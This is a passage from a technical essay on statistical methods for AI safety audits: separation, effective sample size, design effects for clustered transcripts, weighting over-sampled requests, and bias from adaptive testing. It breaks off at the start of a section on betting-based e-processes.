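Statisticians call this situation separation. The best-fitting log odds for a category with no failures are minus infinity, but software often prints a finite number. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, show this with a survey about trips to a lake in Texas, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it. The standard logistic regression function in R, a widely used statistics program, gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. They warn that an analyst could conclude that the fee has no effect and remove it from the model.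 In an audit, the analyst would be dropping the column for a category because it had no failures. The model would then count requests from every other category as evidence about this one, just as a model without shock gives a patient in shock an n* of hundreds.

Zero failures are common when auditors test each prompt only a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports that, for several models, a large majority of prompts produced no failures in a shallow test. The paper also compared five attempts per prompt with 150. Of the prompts that Qwen 2.5 7B handled safely all five times, 16% produced an unsafe response in the longer run, compared with 3.8% for Gemma 3n E4B, another small model. The text of the prompts helped to predict which ones would fail later, so features that prompts share can be informative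 even when no prompt has failed yet. But the paper used these predictions only to decide which prompts to test further, and did not treat them as calibrated probabilities.

One possible repair is to estimate the rate with Firth's correction, which adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*, where they treat separation as usually due to chance rather than a sign that some group has no risk. For a single category, the correction is the same as adding half a failure and half a safe transcript. The estimated failure rate becomes 0.5/61, or 0.82%, for a category with 60 clean transcripts and 0.04% for one with 1,200, and n* is almost exactly the category's own count.

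Other penalties are less dependable. Ridge regression also shrinks the weights towards zero, but analysts usually choose its penalty strength by checking how well the model predicts held-out data. Šinkovec and colleagues show that when the categories appear to predict the outcome perfectly, this method can select a penalty of zero, which makes the estimate infinite again.

A simpler argument, which needs no penalties, works for a model with only category columns. The logistic n* equals n_c at every failure rate above zero, however small, so it is reasonable to use n_c at zero too.

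No such argument works when categories share features. In the child-overdose example, the 85 came from assuming equal outcome variances, which at low rates means roughly equal failure rates. If overdose questions instead fail ten times as often as dose questions, the logistic formula gives an n* of about 36 for child overdoses. If they fail a tenth as often, it gives about 115. An audit with no failures is compatible with all three values if the rates are low enough, so the auditor cannot tell from the transcripts alone how much evidence they contain. The auditor has to assume something about the relative failure rates, either directly or through the choice of penalty.

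### A correct model and a random sample

Even where the formula gives a sensible number, the number is only as good as two assumptions behind it.

First, n* is calculated as if the model were correct. A model of the invented audit with no category columns treats all 2,160 transcripts as alike and gives a self-harm request an n* of 2,160, while a model with the columns gives it 60. The auditor cannot tell from the formula that the larger number is the wrong one. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the uncertainty due to a limited sample from the uncertainty due to modelling choices and to applying a model in a new setting. In his talk, Steyerberg describes an experiment that varied all three, using 59,400 models of whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Larger samples considerably reduced the sampling uncertainty,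 but the other two kinds remained large.

Modelling choices can matter a great deal, even among experts working in good faith. Steyerberg recalls a project in which 29 teams used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Each team could have computed a reasonably large n* for its own model despite this disagreement.

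The method also assumes that the records are independent random draws from the population of interest. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that both the estimated risk and its uncertainty may be unreliable when the data do not represent the target population. The clinical data come closer to meeting the assumption than most audits do, since each row is a different patient who really had a heart attack. In the invented audit, the formula gives 1,200 for medication even if the ten transcripts from each scenario always share one outcome, because XᵀX counts each transcript as a separate row.

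### What an auditor can keep

The variance ratio carries over to audits because it does not depend on regression or medicine. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses the same idea for studies that combine human labels with model-predicted labels. It defines the effective sample size as the number of human labels that would, on their own, give an equally narrow confidence interval. An auditor can keep the ratio but estimate the prediction variance from how the transcripts were collected, including which ones share a scenario. When failures are absent or very rare, the ratio needs to be replaced. Matching upper bounds instead of variances gives the bound-equivalent sample size, which is the number of independent clean transcripts that would give the same bound.

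Effective sample size can also be interpreted as the number of "cases like this one" in an audit, provided that the auditor lists the features that make cases alike. Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling a patient that a prediction is effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age and with similar illnesses. They note that the patient might then ask, "but were any of them women?" A parent could similarly ask whether any of the cases in an audit of medication questions involved children. In the invented audit, 260 of the 1,200 did.

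Clinical thresholds for n* do not carry over to audits. Steyerberg tentatively suggests a minimum n* of 10 for patients with rare profiles. That may be enough to give a patient a rough idea of a substantial risk, but ten clean transcripts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. *A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) instead lists n* among several quantities for which researchers can set their own target before collecting data. An auditor can likewise set a target n* for each category, based on the highest failure rate that would be acceptable there.

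## Reduce the count for transcripts that share a source

Each of the 120 medication scenarios in the invented audit produced ten transcripts, but these are not ten independent tests. If the assistant has the wrong dose for the painkiller in one scenario, it will probably fail most of the ten, and if it has the right dose, it will probably pass them all. After reading two or three, the auditor learns little from the rest about this scenario, and even less about medication questions in general.

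Transcripts that share a source form a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second transcript from the same scenario fails if the first one did. With a failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.2, that chance is about 21%.

### The design effect

Score each transcript 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe outcome, so that each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Two scores from the same cluster have covariance ρσ², and scores from different clusters are independent. The sum of the m scores in one cluster then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

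Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's failure rate. Averaging over k clusters divides it by k. With n = km transcripts in total, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var(p̂) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The variance for n independent transcripts is σ²/n, so the factor in brackets is how much clustering inflates the variance. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect.

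| ρ | Design effect for m = 10 | What 1,200 transcripts are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 632 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 429 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 261 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 188 |
| 1 | 10 | 120 |

At ρ = 0, every transcript counts in full. At ρ = 1, the ten transcripts from a scenario always agree, so only the number of scenarios matters. The medication category is equivalent to about 429 independent transcripts at ρ = 0.2 and 120 at ρ = 1, the worst case. The 20 transcripts on child overdoses come from two scenarios, so they are equivalent to about seven independent transcripts at ρ = 0.2 and two at ρ = 1.

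The medication claim covers questions that nobody on the audit team wrote down, so the 120 scenarios are a sample, and differences between them are a source of sampling error. If the claim were only about those 120 scenarios, the differences would not add sampling error, and the fact that the assistant passed 1,200 times would be a good reason not to reduce the count.

### How large ρ is in practice

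Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, put 120 questions, such as who the best estate agent in a city is, to four AI models five times each and recorded whether each answer named a person. Within questions, ρ was 0.258, so with 20 answers per question the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. The design effect varied by market, from 2.31 for Poland to 8.86 for the Baltic states, so the 600 Polish answers were worth about 260 and the 780 Baltic answers about 88. An auditor who applied one average ρ to every category could misjudge which categories have more evidence.

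Safety test reports seldom include ρ. None of the nine developer disclosures that Kaur reviewed described how the trials depended on one another. Published counts sometimes allow a rough estimate. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, collected 840 responses from a small open model, OLMo-3-Instruct, using 20 test items with 42 responses each. Of the 48 harmful responses, 29 came from one item and 19 from seven others. Those counts imply a ρ between 0.41 and 0.47, depending on how the 19 were divided, so the 840 responses are worth only 41 to 47 independent ones. Without the item that produced 29 harmful responses, the harmful rate would have been 2.4% instead of 5.7%.

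A second estimate of ρ comes from Broadwater and Broadwater's test of Qwen 2.5 7B, in which certain prompts produced most of the unsafe responses. If the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for rates between 0 and 1), ρ is about 0.6 in the run with five tries per prompt and almost the same in the run with 150.

Both estimates come from repeating a prompt or lightly rewording it. Ten transcripts with different details should be less alike, so 0.2 is plausible for the medication scenarios, but these figures don't establish it. Shared templates can produce very high correlations. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, and the whole set provided as much evidence as 127 to 133 independent questions.

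ρ also depends on the model under test. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted people's survey answers ten times each. On a question about vaccine safety, ρ was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. A value of ρ taken from a test of one model could therefore be much too high or too low for another.

### Estimating ρ when there are failures, and when there are none

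One way to estimate ρ uses pairs of transcripts. Let p be the failure rate and q the share of same-scenario pairs in which both transcripts fail. Then

ρ ≈ (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Suppose an earlier version of the assistant failed 24 of the same 1,200 medication tests, or 2%. Three scenarios had four failures each, two had three each and six had one each. Each scenario's ten transcripts make 45 pairs, so the 120 scenarios contain 5,400 pairs. Both transcripts failed in 24 of those pairs, so q is 0.44%, compared with 0.04% if failures were independent, and ρ is about 0.21.

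The current version had no failures, so p and q are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. A category with no failures can't show whether failures would have clustered. A few failures barely help. With one failure, the estimate is about zero whatever the true ρ is, because there is no other failure to pair it with. With two, the estimate is about 0.11 if they share a scenario and about zero if they don't, so moving one failure to a different scenario could change the effective sample size of the 1,200 transcripts from about 600 to about 1,200.

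The auditor therefore has to estimate ρ from other data or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. The best source is probably the same set of scenarios run on an earlier version that did fail sometimes. Another option is to apply a stricter standard, such as counting leaky replies as failures, and use the ρ for that. Either estimate could differ from the true ρ for the current version. For example, a developer might have fixed the scattered failures and left a few scenarios that fail repeatedly, which would raise ρ. Kaur's reporting template allows either an estimate from the test itself or an upper limit on ρ. For the medication category, a sensible report would give an effective sample size of 429, with the source of the 0.2, and also 120, which requires no estimate of ρ.

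### Unequal and nested clusters

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports that Kish's textbook on survey sampling allows the average cluster size in place of m when clusters differ in size. This approximation is poor if the sizes vary a lot. Repeating the derivation with clusters of size mᵢ replaces m with Σmᵢ²/n, which gives large clusters more influence. If half the medication scenarios had two transcripts and half had 18, the average would still be ten, but Σmᵢ²/n would be 16.4. At ρ = 0.2, the category's effective sample size would be 294 transcripts instead of 429.

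Clusters can also be nested. Each medication scenario might involve five simulated users, with two runs for each. Each transcript then shares both user and scenario with one other transcript, and only the scenario with eight more. If the correlations are 0.6 for the same user and 0.15 for different users, the design effect is 1 + 1 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.15 = 2.8. A single ρ of 0.2, the average correlation with the other nine transcripts, gives the same result. The auditor can therefore usually ignore the inner layers and cluster at the outermost level, where the sources are independent.

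If one writer produced all 120 scenarios by rewording 30 ideas, the clusters are the ideas rather than the scenarios, and the effective sample size could be as low as 30. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of how well models resist AI-written scams, groups all the variants of a scenario family into one cluster, which gives it 20 clusters.

The self-harm category needs no reduction, because the auditor drew one transcript per user. A few repeat users would not have mattered much if the auditor had drawn transcripts at random from all traffic. In Anglin's simulations of such draws, with about 2.6 texts per person, ordinary intervals were accurate. The count needs correcting when the auditor picks sources first and then takes several transcripts from each. The agent transcripts also come in groups, but a design effect alone cannot correct their count, because the tester adapted each attempt to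 earlier results.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

If a category has a reasonable number of failures, the auditor can compute a clustered standard error instead of using ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this method from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. For each cluster, the auditor adds up the differences between its scores and the overall mean, then squares the total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares divided by n². When outcomes within a cluster are alike, the differences accumulate instead of largely cancelling, so the standard error is larger.

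The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one. Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured this ratio for Anthropic models on three standard tests. It was 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so those questions were worth about 1,030 independent ones. It was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, so its 2,500 questions were worth about 710. It was 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now automates the calculation.

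The cluster bootstrap reaches a similar result by simulation. It draws whole clusters at random with replacement, keeps every transcript in them, recomputes the rate and repeats this thousands of times. It is most useful for statistics with no simple standard error formula. Drawing single transcripts instead ignores the clustering, and Żatuchin found that this made some intervals about a third too narrow.

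In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) audited which brands AI assistants recommend. The audit had about 37,000 runs, but an extension of it used 50 prompts, with 750 runs for each model configuration. For the extension, they used a cluster bootstrap that resampled prompts, which gave appreciably wider intervals than treating observations as independent.

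Both methods need plenty of clusters. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026), a bootstrap procedure designed to be right 95% of the time was right in 90.6% to 93.5% of simulations with 40 clusters, while a more cautious rule based on the t distribution reached at least 96.4%. Anglin recommends a similar correction, which multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the 95% critical value with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. With 20 clusters, this removes a further 12%. Ignoring clusters is much worse. When Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with ρ near 0.11, the unadjusted 95% interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

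Rare failures make margins of error unreliable even when the clusters are right. One of Burnat and Davidson's main results on harmful responses had a p-value of 0.025 with clustered standard errors and 0.18 with a cluster bootstrap. They attribute the difference to the small number of harmful responses. With no failures, both methods give a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared several methods on small simulated datasets with clusters, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate at every sample size. That model uses the beta-binomial distribution, which can also give an upper bound on the failure rate when clustered data contain no failures.

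### More scenarios or more runs per scenario

As m grows, the effective sample size of a single cluster approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.2, each scenario counts for at most five independent transcripts, and the 120 medication scenarios together for at most 600, however many times the auditor runs them. Going from ten to 20 transcripts per scenario would raise the category's effective sample size from 429 to 500. Using the same 1,200 extra transcripts on 120 new scenarios would raise it to 857.

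Anglin gives a similar example with 400 hand-labelled texts, a true rate of 90% and ρ = 0.1. With ten texts per person, the 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points on either side of the estimate. With 50 texts per person, which means only eight people, it extends 9.3 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to spend a fixed budget on a general knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that put new questions first.

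New scenarios cost more than new runs, however, because someone has to write and check them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) derives the best number of runs for a given budget. In terms of ρ, it is

m* = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a scenario / cost of a run ).

If a new scenario costs 25 times as much as running and grading one transcript, the best number of transcripts per scenario is ten at ρ = 0.2 and four at ρ = 0.6. If scenarios cost nothing, as when the auditor samples prompts from a large existing collection, one transcript per scenario is best.

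An auditor needs at least two transcripts from some scenarios to estimate ρ, and running one prompt many times can reveal a failure that happens once in a hundred tries. Repeated runs help with either only if the model's answers can vary between them. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, ran 225 short stories 6,750 times in total with the models' randomness set to zero. The answers hardly changed between runs, so treating them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

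## Correct for transcripts that were deliberately over-sampled

Finding failures by grading random traffic takes a lot of work. If an assistant fails once in 1,000 requests, estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 failures, or about 100,000 random transcripts, according to a rule for rare events that Owen derives in *Monte Carlo* (2018). Auditors can reduce this work by grading a larger share of the requests that look risky. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes a similar method for estimating how much rule-breaking content a platform catches, because simpler sampling could burden companies disproportionately.

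Over-sampling distorts the raw failure rate, but the auditor can correct the rate if they know each request's chance of selection. Scenarios that someone wrote have no known chance of selection, so they need different treatment.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests in a month and a classifier flags 5% of them as risky. The assistant fails 2% of the flagged requests and 0.01% of the rest, but the auditor doesn't know these rates. The auditor grades 500 random transcripts from each group, so a flagged request has a 1 in 10 chance of selection and any other request has a 1 in 190 chance.

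A transcript's sampling weight is the inverse of its selection probability, the standard starting point that Haziza and Beaumont describe in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*. Each flagged transcript therefore represents 10 requests, and each of the others represents 190. To estimate the overall failure rate, the auditor divides the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all the transcripts. The flagged transcripts would typically contain about ten failures, which represent 100 failed requests in 100,000, or 0.1%, close to the true rate of 0.11%. Without weights, ten failures in 1,000 transcripts would give 1%, about nine times the true rate.

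Weights affect a category's rate only if selection probabilities differ within the category. If the auditor grades one in ten self-harm requests and one in 1,000 of everything else, all the self-harm transcripts have the same weight, which cancels out of the self-harm rate.

Unequal probabilities can also arise by accident. *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, by Kalton, Brick and Lê, gives the example of a survey that picks households with equal probability and then one person from each, so people in large households have a smaller chance of selection. Similarly, drawing one transcript per user gives each request from a heavy user a smaller chance of selection. In the invented audit, each of the 60 users in the self-harm sample had sent only one self-harm request, so the weights are equal and the count stays at 60.

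### Kish's effective sample size

The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple measure of how much precision unequal weights cost. Assume that the outcomes Yᵢ are independent, that they all have the same variance σ², and that the weights wᵢ are fixed. Then

Var(ΣwᵢYᵢ / Σwᵢ) = σ² × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)².

The average of n equally weighted outcomes has variance σ²/n, so the weighted sample is as precise as a random sample of size

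n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

If ten of the 60 self-harm users had sent four requests each and the other 50 had sent one each, the effective sample size would be 90²/210, or about 39. That estimate is reasonable if heavy users' requests fail about as often as everyone else's.

For the 500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts, the formula gives

(500 × 10 + 500 × 190)² / (500 × 10² + 500 × 190²) ≈ 552,

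as if over-sampling had wasted almost half the work. But the assumption of equal variances is badly wrong here. The outcome variance p(1 − p) is about 200 times larger for flagged requests than for the rest.

Kalton and colleagues give the variance without that assumption. Each separately sampled group, or stratum, contributes its squared share of the population times its outcome variance, divided by the number sampled from it:

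0.05² × (0.02 × 0.98)/500 + 0.95² × (0.0001 × 0.9999)/500 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

The outcome of one random transcript from all traffic has a variance of 0.001095 × 0.998905, or about 0.0011. Dividing this by the variance of the estimate gives about 3,900. The 1,000 transcripts are therefore as informative about the overall rate as 3,900 random ones, because the auditor drew half of them from the 5% of traffic that contains 91% of the failures.

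Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for where the failures are. If the two failure rates were swapped, the formula would still give 552, but the correct figure would be about 527. The error can also be large in the other direction. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 transcripts, using the original failure rates.

| Flagged transcripts | Other transcripts | Kish's effective sample size | Random transcripts with the same variance |
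| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 | 552 | 3,900 |
| 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 990 | 861 | 220 |

An auditor who chose between these designs by Kish's formula would rank the best one last.

According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, Kish derived his formula for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. Kalton and colleagues warn against using it indiscriminately. In their example, two strata contain 80% and 20% of the population, with rates of 5% and 50% and equal sample sizes. The true design effect is 0.67, so the sample is more precise than a random one of the same size. Kish's formula gives 1.36, and it can never give a value below 1.

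*An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* (Spencer, 2000) gives a correction for outcomes correlated with the selection probabilities. Its simple version raises the effective sample size only from 552 to about 562, because it still assumes that the remaining variation in outcomes is unrelated to the weights. For a sample with a few strata, calculating the variance stratum by stratum is better.

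The figure of 3,900 is weak because it depends on the true failure rates. In about 95% of such audits, the 500 unflagged transcripts would contain no failures. That stratum's estimated variance would then be zero, and the same calculation would give about 10,000 instead of 3,900. Yet 500 clean transcripts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in unflagged traffic. A rate of 0.6% there would alone add 0.57 percentage points to the overall rate, five times the true total. Over-sampling risky requests therefore improves the estimate of the overall rate much more than the upper bound.

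### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest uses over-sampling to measure how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that went to violating content, rather than the share of posts that broke the rules. Facebook (2019) explained its own measurements in a similar way: a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample. Pinterest's system works as follows:

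1. For each item, count the day's views, C, and collect a risk score, s, from the company's existing safety models. Items without a score get a typical value, such as the day's median.
2. Calculate a selection score, C^ν × (s^γ + ε). In production, ν and γ are both 1, so the selection score is roughly views times risk. The small constant ε keeps every item selectable.
3. Draw the day's sample, giving each item a draw probability, p, equal to its selection score divided by the sum of all the selection scores.
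4. Have a language model label each sampled item, with Y = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. (Pinterest checks these labels against human judgments and can correct the rate for labelling errors.)
5. Estimate the share of views that went to violations as Σ(C × Y/p) / Σ(C/p).

The last step divides the estimated number of violating views by the estimated number of all views, which makes it a ratio estimator. With the production settings, the views cancel in each item's weight, C/p, leaving it proportional to 1/(s + ε). An item with a risk score of 0.8 is about eight times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular item with a score of 0.1, but counts only about an eighth as much once sampled. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

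The same sample provides rates for many segments, such as countries, parts of the app and content of different ages. For each sampled item, Pinterest stores the number of views from each segment. To estimate the rate for search, for example, it replaces C in both sums with the item's search views. If its logs give the exact total of search views, it can divide by that total instead of estimating it. An auditor could likewise draw one weighted sample of traffic and calculate a rate for every category. But each rate depends only on the sampled transcripts in that category, so a large daily sample may still contain very little evidence about a narrow category.

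### Why Pinterest also counts violations

Pinterest's dashboards show Kish's effective sample size, with C/p as the weight, alongside the share of sampled items that are violations. Dobi and colleagues show why both are needed with a simulation of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% are violations. They repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 items under different settings and measured how much the estimated rate varied.

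| Selection score | Kish's effective sample size | Violations in the sample | Width of 95% interval, relative to second row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views only | 10,000 | 50 | 1.85 |
| Views × risk score | 4,300 | 190 | 1.00 |
| Views × a severely degraded risk score | 4,900 | 80 | 1.63 |
| Views × risk score to the fourth power | about 100 | 2,000 | 2.9 |

Using the risk score cuts Kish's effective sample size by more than half but narrows the interval by 46%. Sampling by views alone would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get an interval that narrow. When the risk score becomes less accurate, the interval widens by 63% because the sample contains fewer than half as many violations. Kish's figure rises slightly in that case, so a team that watched only that figure would miss the problem.

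Counting violations is also not enough. When sampling uses the fourth power of the risk score, a fifth of the sampled items are violations, but a handful of items with very large weights dominate every estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest emphasis on the risk score that finds enough violations, while keeping the effective sample size above a minimum. In production, including the risk score in sampling multiplied the share of violations by 6 to 11 in three policy areas.

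### Importance sampling and the effective number of failures

Kish's formula is also standard in importance sampling, which simulates draws from a convenient distribution instead of the target. It weights each draw by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the distribution used. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define the true effective sample size as a ratio of variances, then trace the approximations that lead from it to Kish's formula. Those approximations remove the outcome from the calculation.

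Kish's figure is never larger than the number of draws, so it cannot show that a design beats random sampling. It is also the same for every quantity estimated from the draws, even if they estimate one well and another very badly. Finally, it doesn't account for duplicates. Redrawing 1,000 items from a weighted sample in proportion to their weights, then giving them equal weights, returns Kish's figure to 1,000 even if they are all copies of one item. An auditor could raise the figure from 552 back to 1,000 this way without reading any new transcripts.

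Owen's notes give an extreme example of a design that beats random sampling. Owen estimates the chance that a software project with ten steps of random length takes more than 70 days, which is about 3 in 100,000. He took 200,000 draws that made long delays more likely in the four critical steps. Kish's effective sample size was about 7,470, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary draws, so the sample was as precise as about 240 million ordinary draws. Kish's figure can also overstate the precision. In one of Elvira and colleagues' tests, where the draws centred on the wrong value, it was always too high, and the error grew with the mismatch.

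Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the outcome before applying the formula. With outcomes of 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe transcript, only the failures remain, so an auditor can treat the result as an effective number of failures:

(Σw over failures)² / (Σw² over failures).

Ten failures among the flagged transcripts have equal weights, so their effective number is 10. About one audit in twenty would also find a failure among the 500 unflagged transcripts. That failure would have a weight of 190, compared with 100 for the other ten combined. It would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.10% to 0.29% and cut the effective number of failures to 2.3, because the estimate would then depend mainly on one transcript. When there are no failures, the formula gives 0/0, and the auditor needs an upper bound instead.

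### A minimum effective sample size in practice

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used a minimum effective sample size to decide which results were precise enough for the main analysis. It measured how much a refusal reduces the chance that a user continues a conversation, which is not a safety rate, and its weights came from estimated probabilities of refusal. It covered 15 deployed models in 19 cells, each combining one model with one set of conversations. A cell needed at least 500 refused conversations, an effective sample size of at least 100 among them, and a 95% interval no more than 12 percentage points wide. Thirteen of the 19 cells passed.

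The effective sample size test did not change that result. Four cells had an effective sample size below 100, but all four also had fewer than 500 refusals. Llama-2-13b-chat had an effective sample size of 698 and still failed, because its interval was 23.2 points wide. It had refused 68% of the risky requests, which left too few comparable conversations without a refusal. The effective sample size did not reflect this shortage because it covered only the refused requests.

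One GPT-3.5-turbo cell passed all three tests with an interval about 4 points wide, but the interval grew to 28 points when Kireyev accounted for repeat users. Kish's formula for weights does not account for clusters, so an audit with weighted and clustered transcripts needs a correction for each. A cluster bootstrap in which each transcript keeps its weight can correct for both. A minimum of 100 would also be too low for most safety claims, since 100 random transcripts with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

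### Requests with no chance of selection

Weighting works only if every request in the target population had some chance of selection. A request with zero probability of selection has no defined weight and never appears in the sample. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), which deals with surveys, lists groups with no sampled members among the problems that reweighting cannot correct. Kish's formula does not account for these missing requests, because it includes only the transcripts the auditor selected.

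Suppose the auditor in the earlier example grades 1,000 flagged transcripts and no unflagged ones. The weights are equal, so Kish's effective sample size is 1,000, and the estimated failure rate for flagged requests is about 2%. The rate for all traffic could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the assistant never fails an unflagged request, to 95.1%, if it fails every one. Grading more flagged transcripts would not narrow that range. OpenAI's forecasts have a similar gap. The company left out conversations with attached files, so the effective sample size for those conversations is zero.

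Pinterest's constant ε prevents such gaps among the items in its logs, but an item with a tiny chance of selection gets a very large weight if it is drawn. Owen describes the safer option of reserving a fixed share of the sample for ordinary random draws from the whole population. If that share is a tenth, no transcript can count for more than ten times as much as it would in a fully random sample.

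An audit can miss a category even when every request had a chance of being selected. A category that makes up one in 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 random draws. If none of its requests appear, the audit contains no direct evidence about that category, however large the effective sample size for all traffic.

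## Count evidence when earlier results decided what was tested next

The testers who produced the 900 agent transcripts in the invented audit chose each attempt after seeing the result of the last one. Corrections for shared sources and unequal selection do not account for this, because they assume that results did not influence what the auditor tested.

Earlier results can influence an audit in three ways. The auditor may stop when the result looks good, move effort towards categories where failures are turning up, or write each new test in response to earlier results. Stopping early makes an ordinary confidence interval miss the true rate more often than it should, and moving effort shifts the estimate itself. When each test depends on earlier results, the tests are not draws from any fixed population, so there is no single rate for the interval to contain.

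### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose an auditor wants to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%. If the size of the audit is fixed in advance, 299 random transcripts with no failures are enough, and so are 473 with one failure or 628 with two. Suppose instead that the auditor checks after 299 transcripts, continues to 473 if there was a failure, and to 628 if there was another. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the first check, but a 9.3% chance of passing at least one of the three.

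Checking the results more often makes a false positive more likely. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation with no real effect, in which an ordinary 5% test applied at 100 points during data collection gave a false positive 37.6% of the time. With unlimited data, the false positive rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

Early stopping is still attractive because it saves work. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trials, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned tests and changed the average score by 0.6 percentage points. That change is small for a score of 50%, but it is larger than many failure rates in safety audits. The tool requires more precision when the measured rate is below 1%, but none of the nine trials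 had a rate that low. It also requires the test items to come in random order.

### Moving effort between categories

An auditor who keeps returning to the categories with the most failures will, on average, underestimate the failure rate in every category. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a broad class of sampling rules. Its smallest example has two categories, A and B. The auditor tests one transcript from each, then a third from the category with more failures, or from A if they are tied. If both have a true failure rate of 10%, the average estimate is about 9.6% for A and only 6% for B.

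B gets a second transcript only if it failed the first time and A did not. Later results are therefore likely to dilute an unlucky failure, while a lucky safe result remains B's final estimate.

*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) shows that the bias can be as large as the ordinary sampling error under the standard UCB1 rule when two or more categories tie for the highest rate. The bias shrinks extremely slowly relative to the sampling error as the audit grows. It also makes tests of whether a rate lies below some limit, the usual form of a safety claim, wrong too often.

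Other rules bias estimates upwards. If an auditor tests a category until the first failure and estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of transcripts, a true rate of 1% gives an average estimate of about 4.7%. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) explains that the direction of the bias depends on whether the results influenced what was sampled, when testing stopped or which average was reported. No single correction factor therefore works for all adaptive audits.

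### Betting against a failure rate

One solution is to treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1%. The auditor sets the odds so that, if the hypothesis is true, no bet makes a profit on average. The running total is called an e-process. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies to continuous monitoring, limits the chance of the total ever reaching 20 to one in 20 if the hypothesis is true. An auditor whose total reaches 20 can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 95% level, no matter how often they looked or why they stopped.

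The simplest bet compares two rates. If the auditor bets on a failure rate of 0.5% against 1%, each transcript multiplies the total by the probability of its outcome at 0.5%, divided by the probability at 1%:

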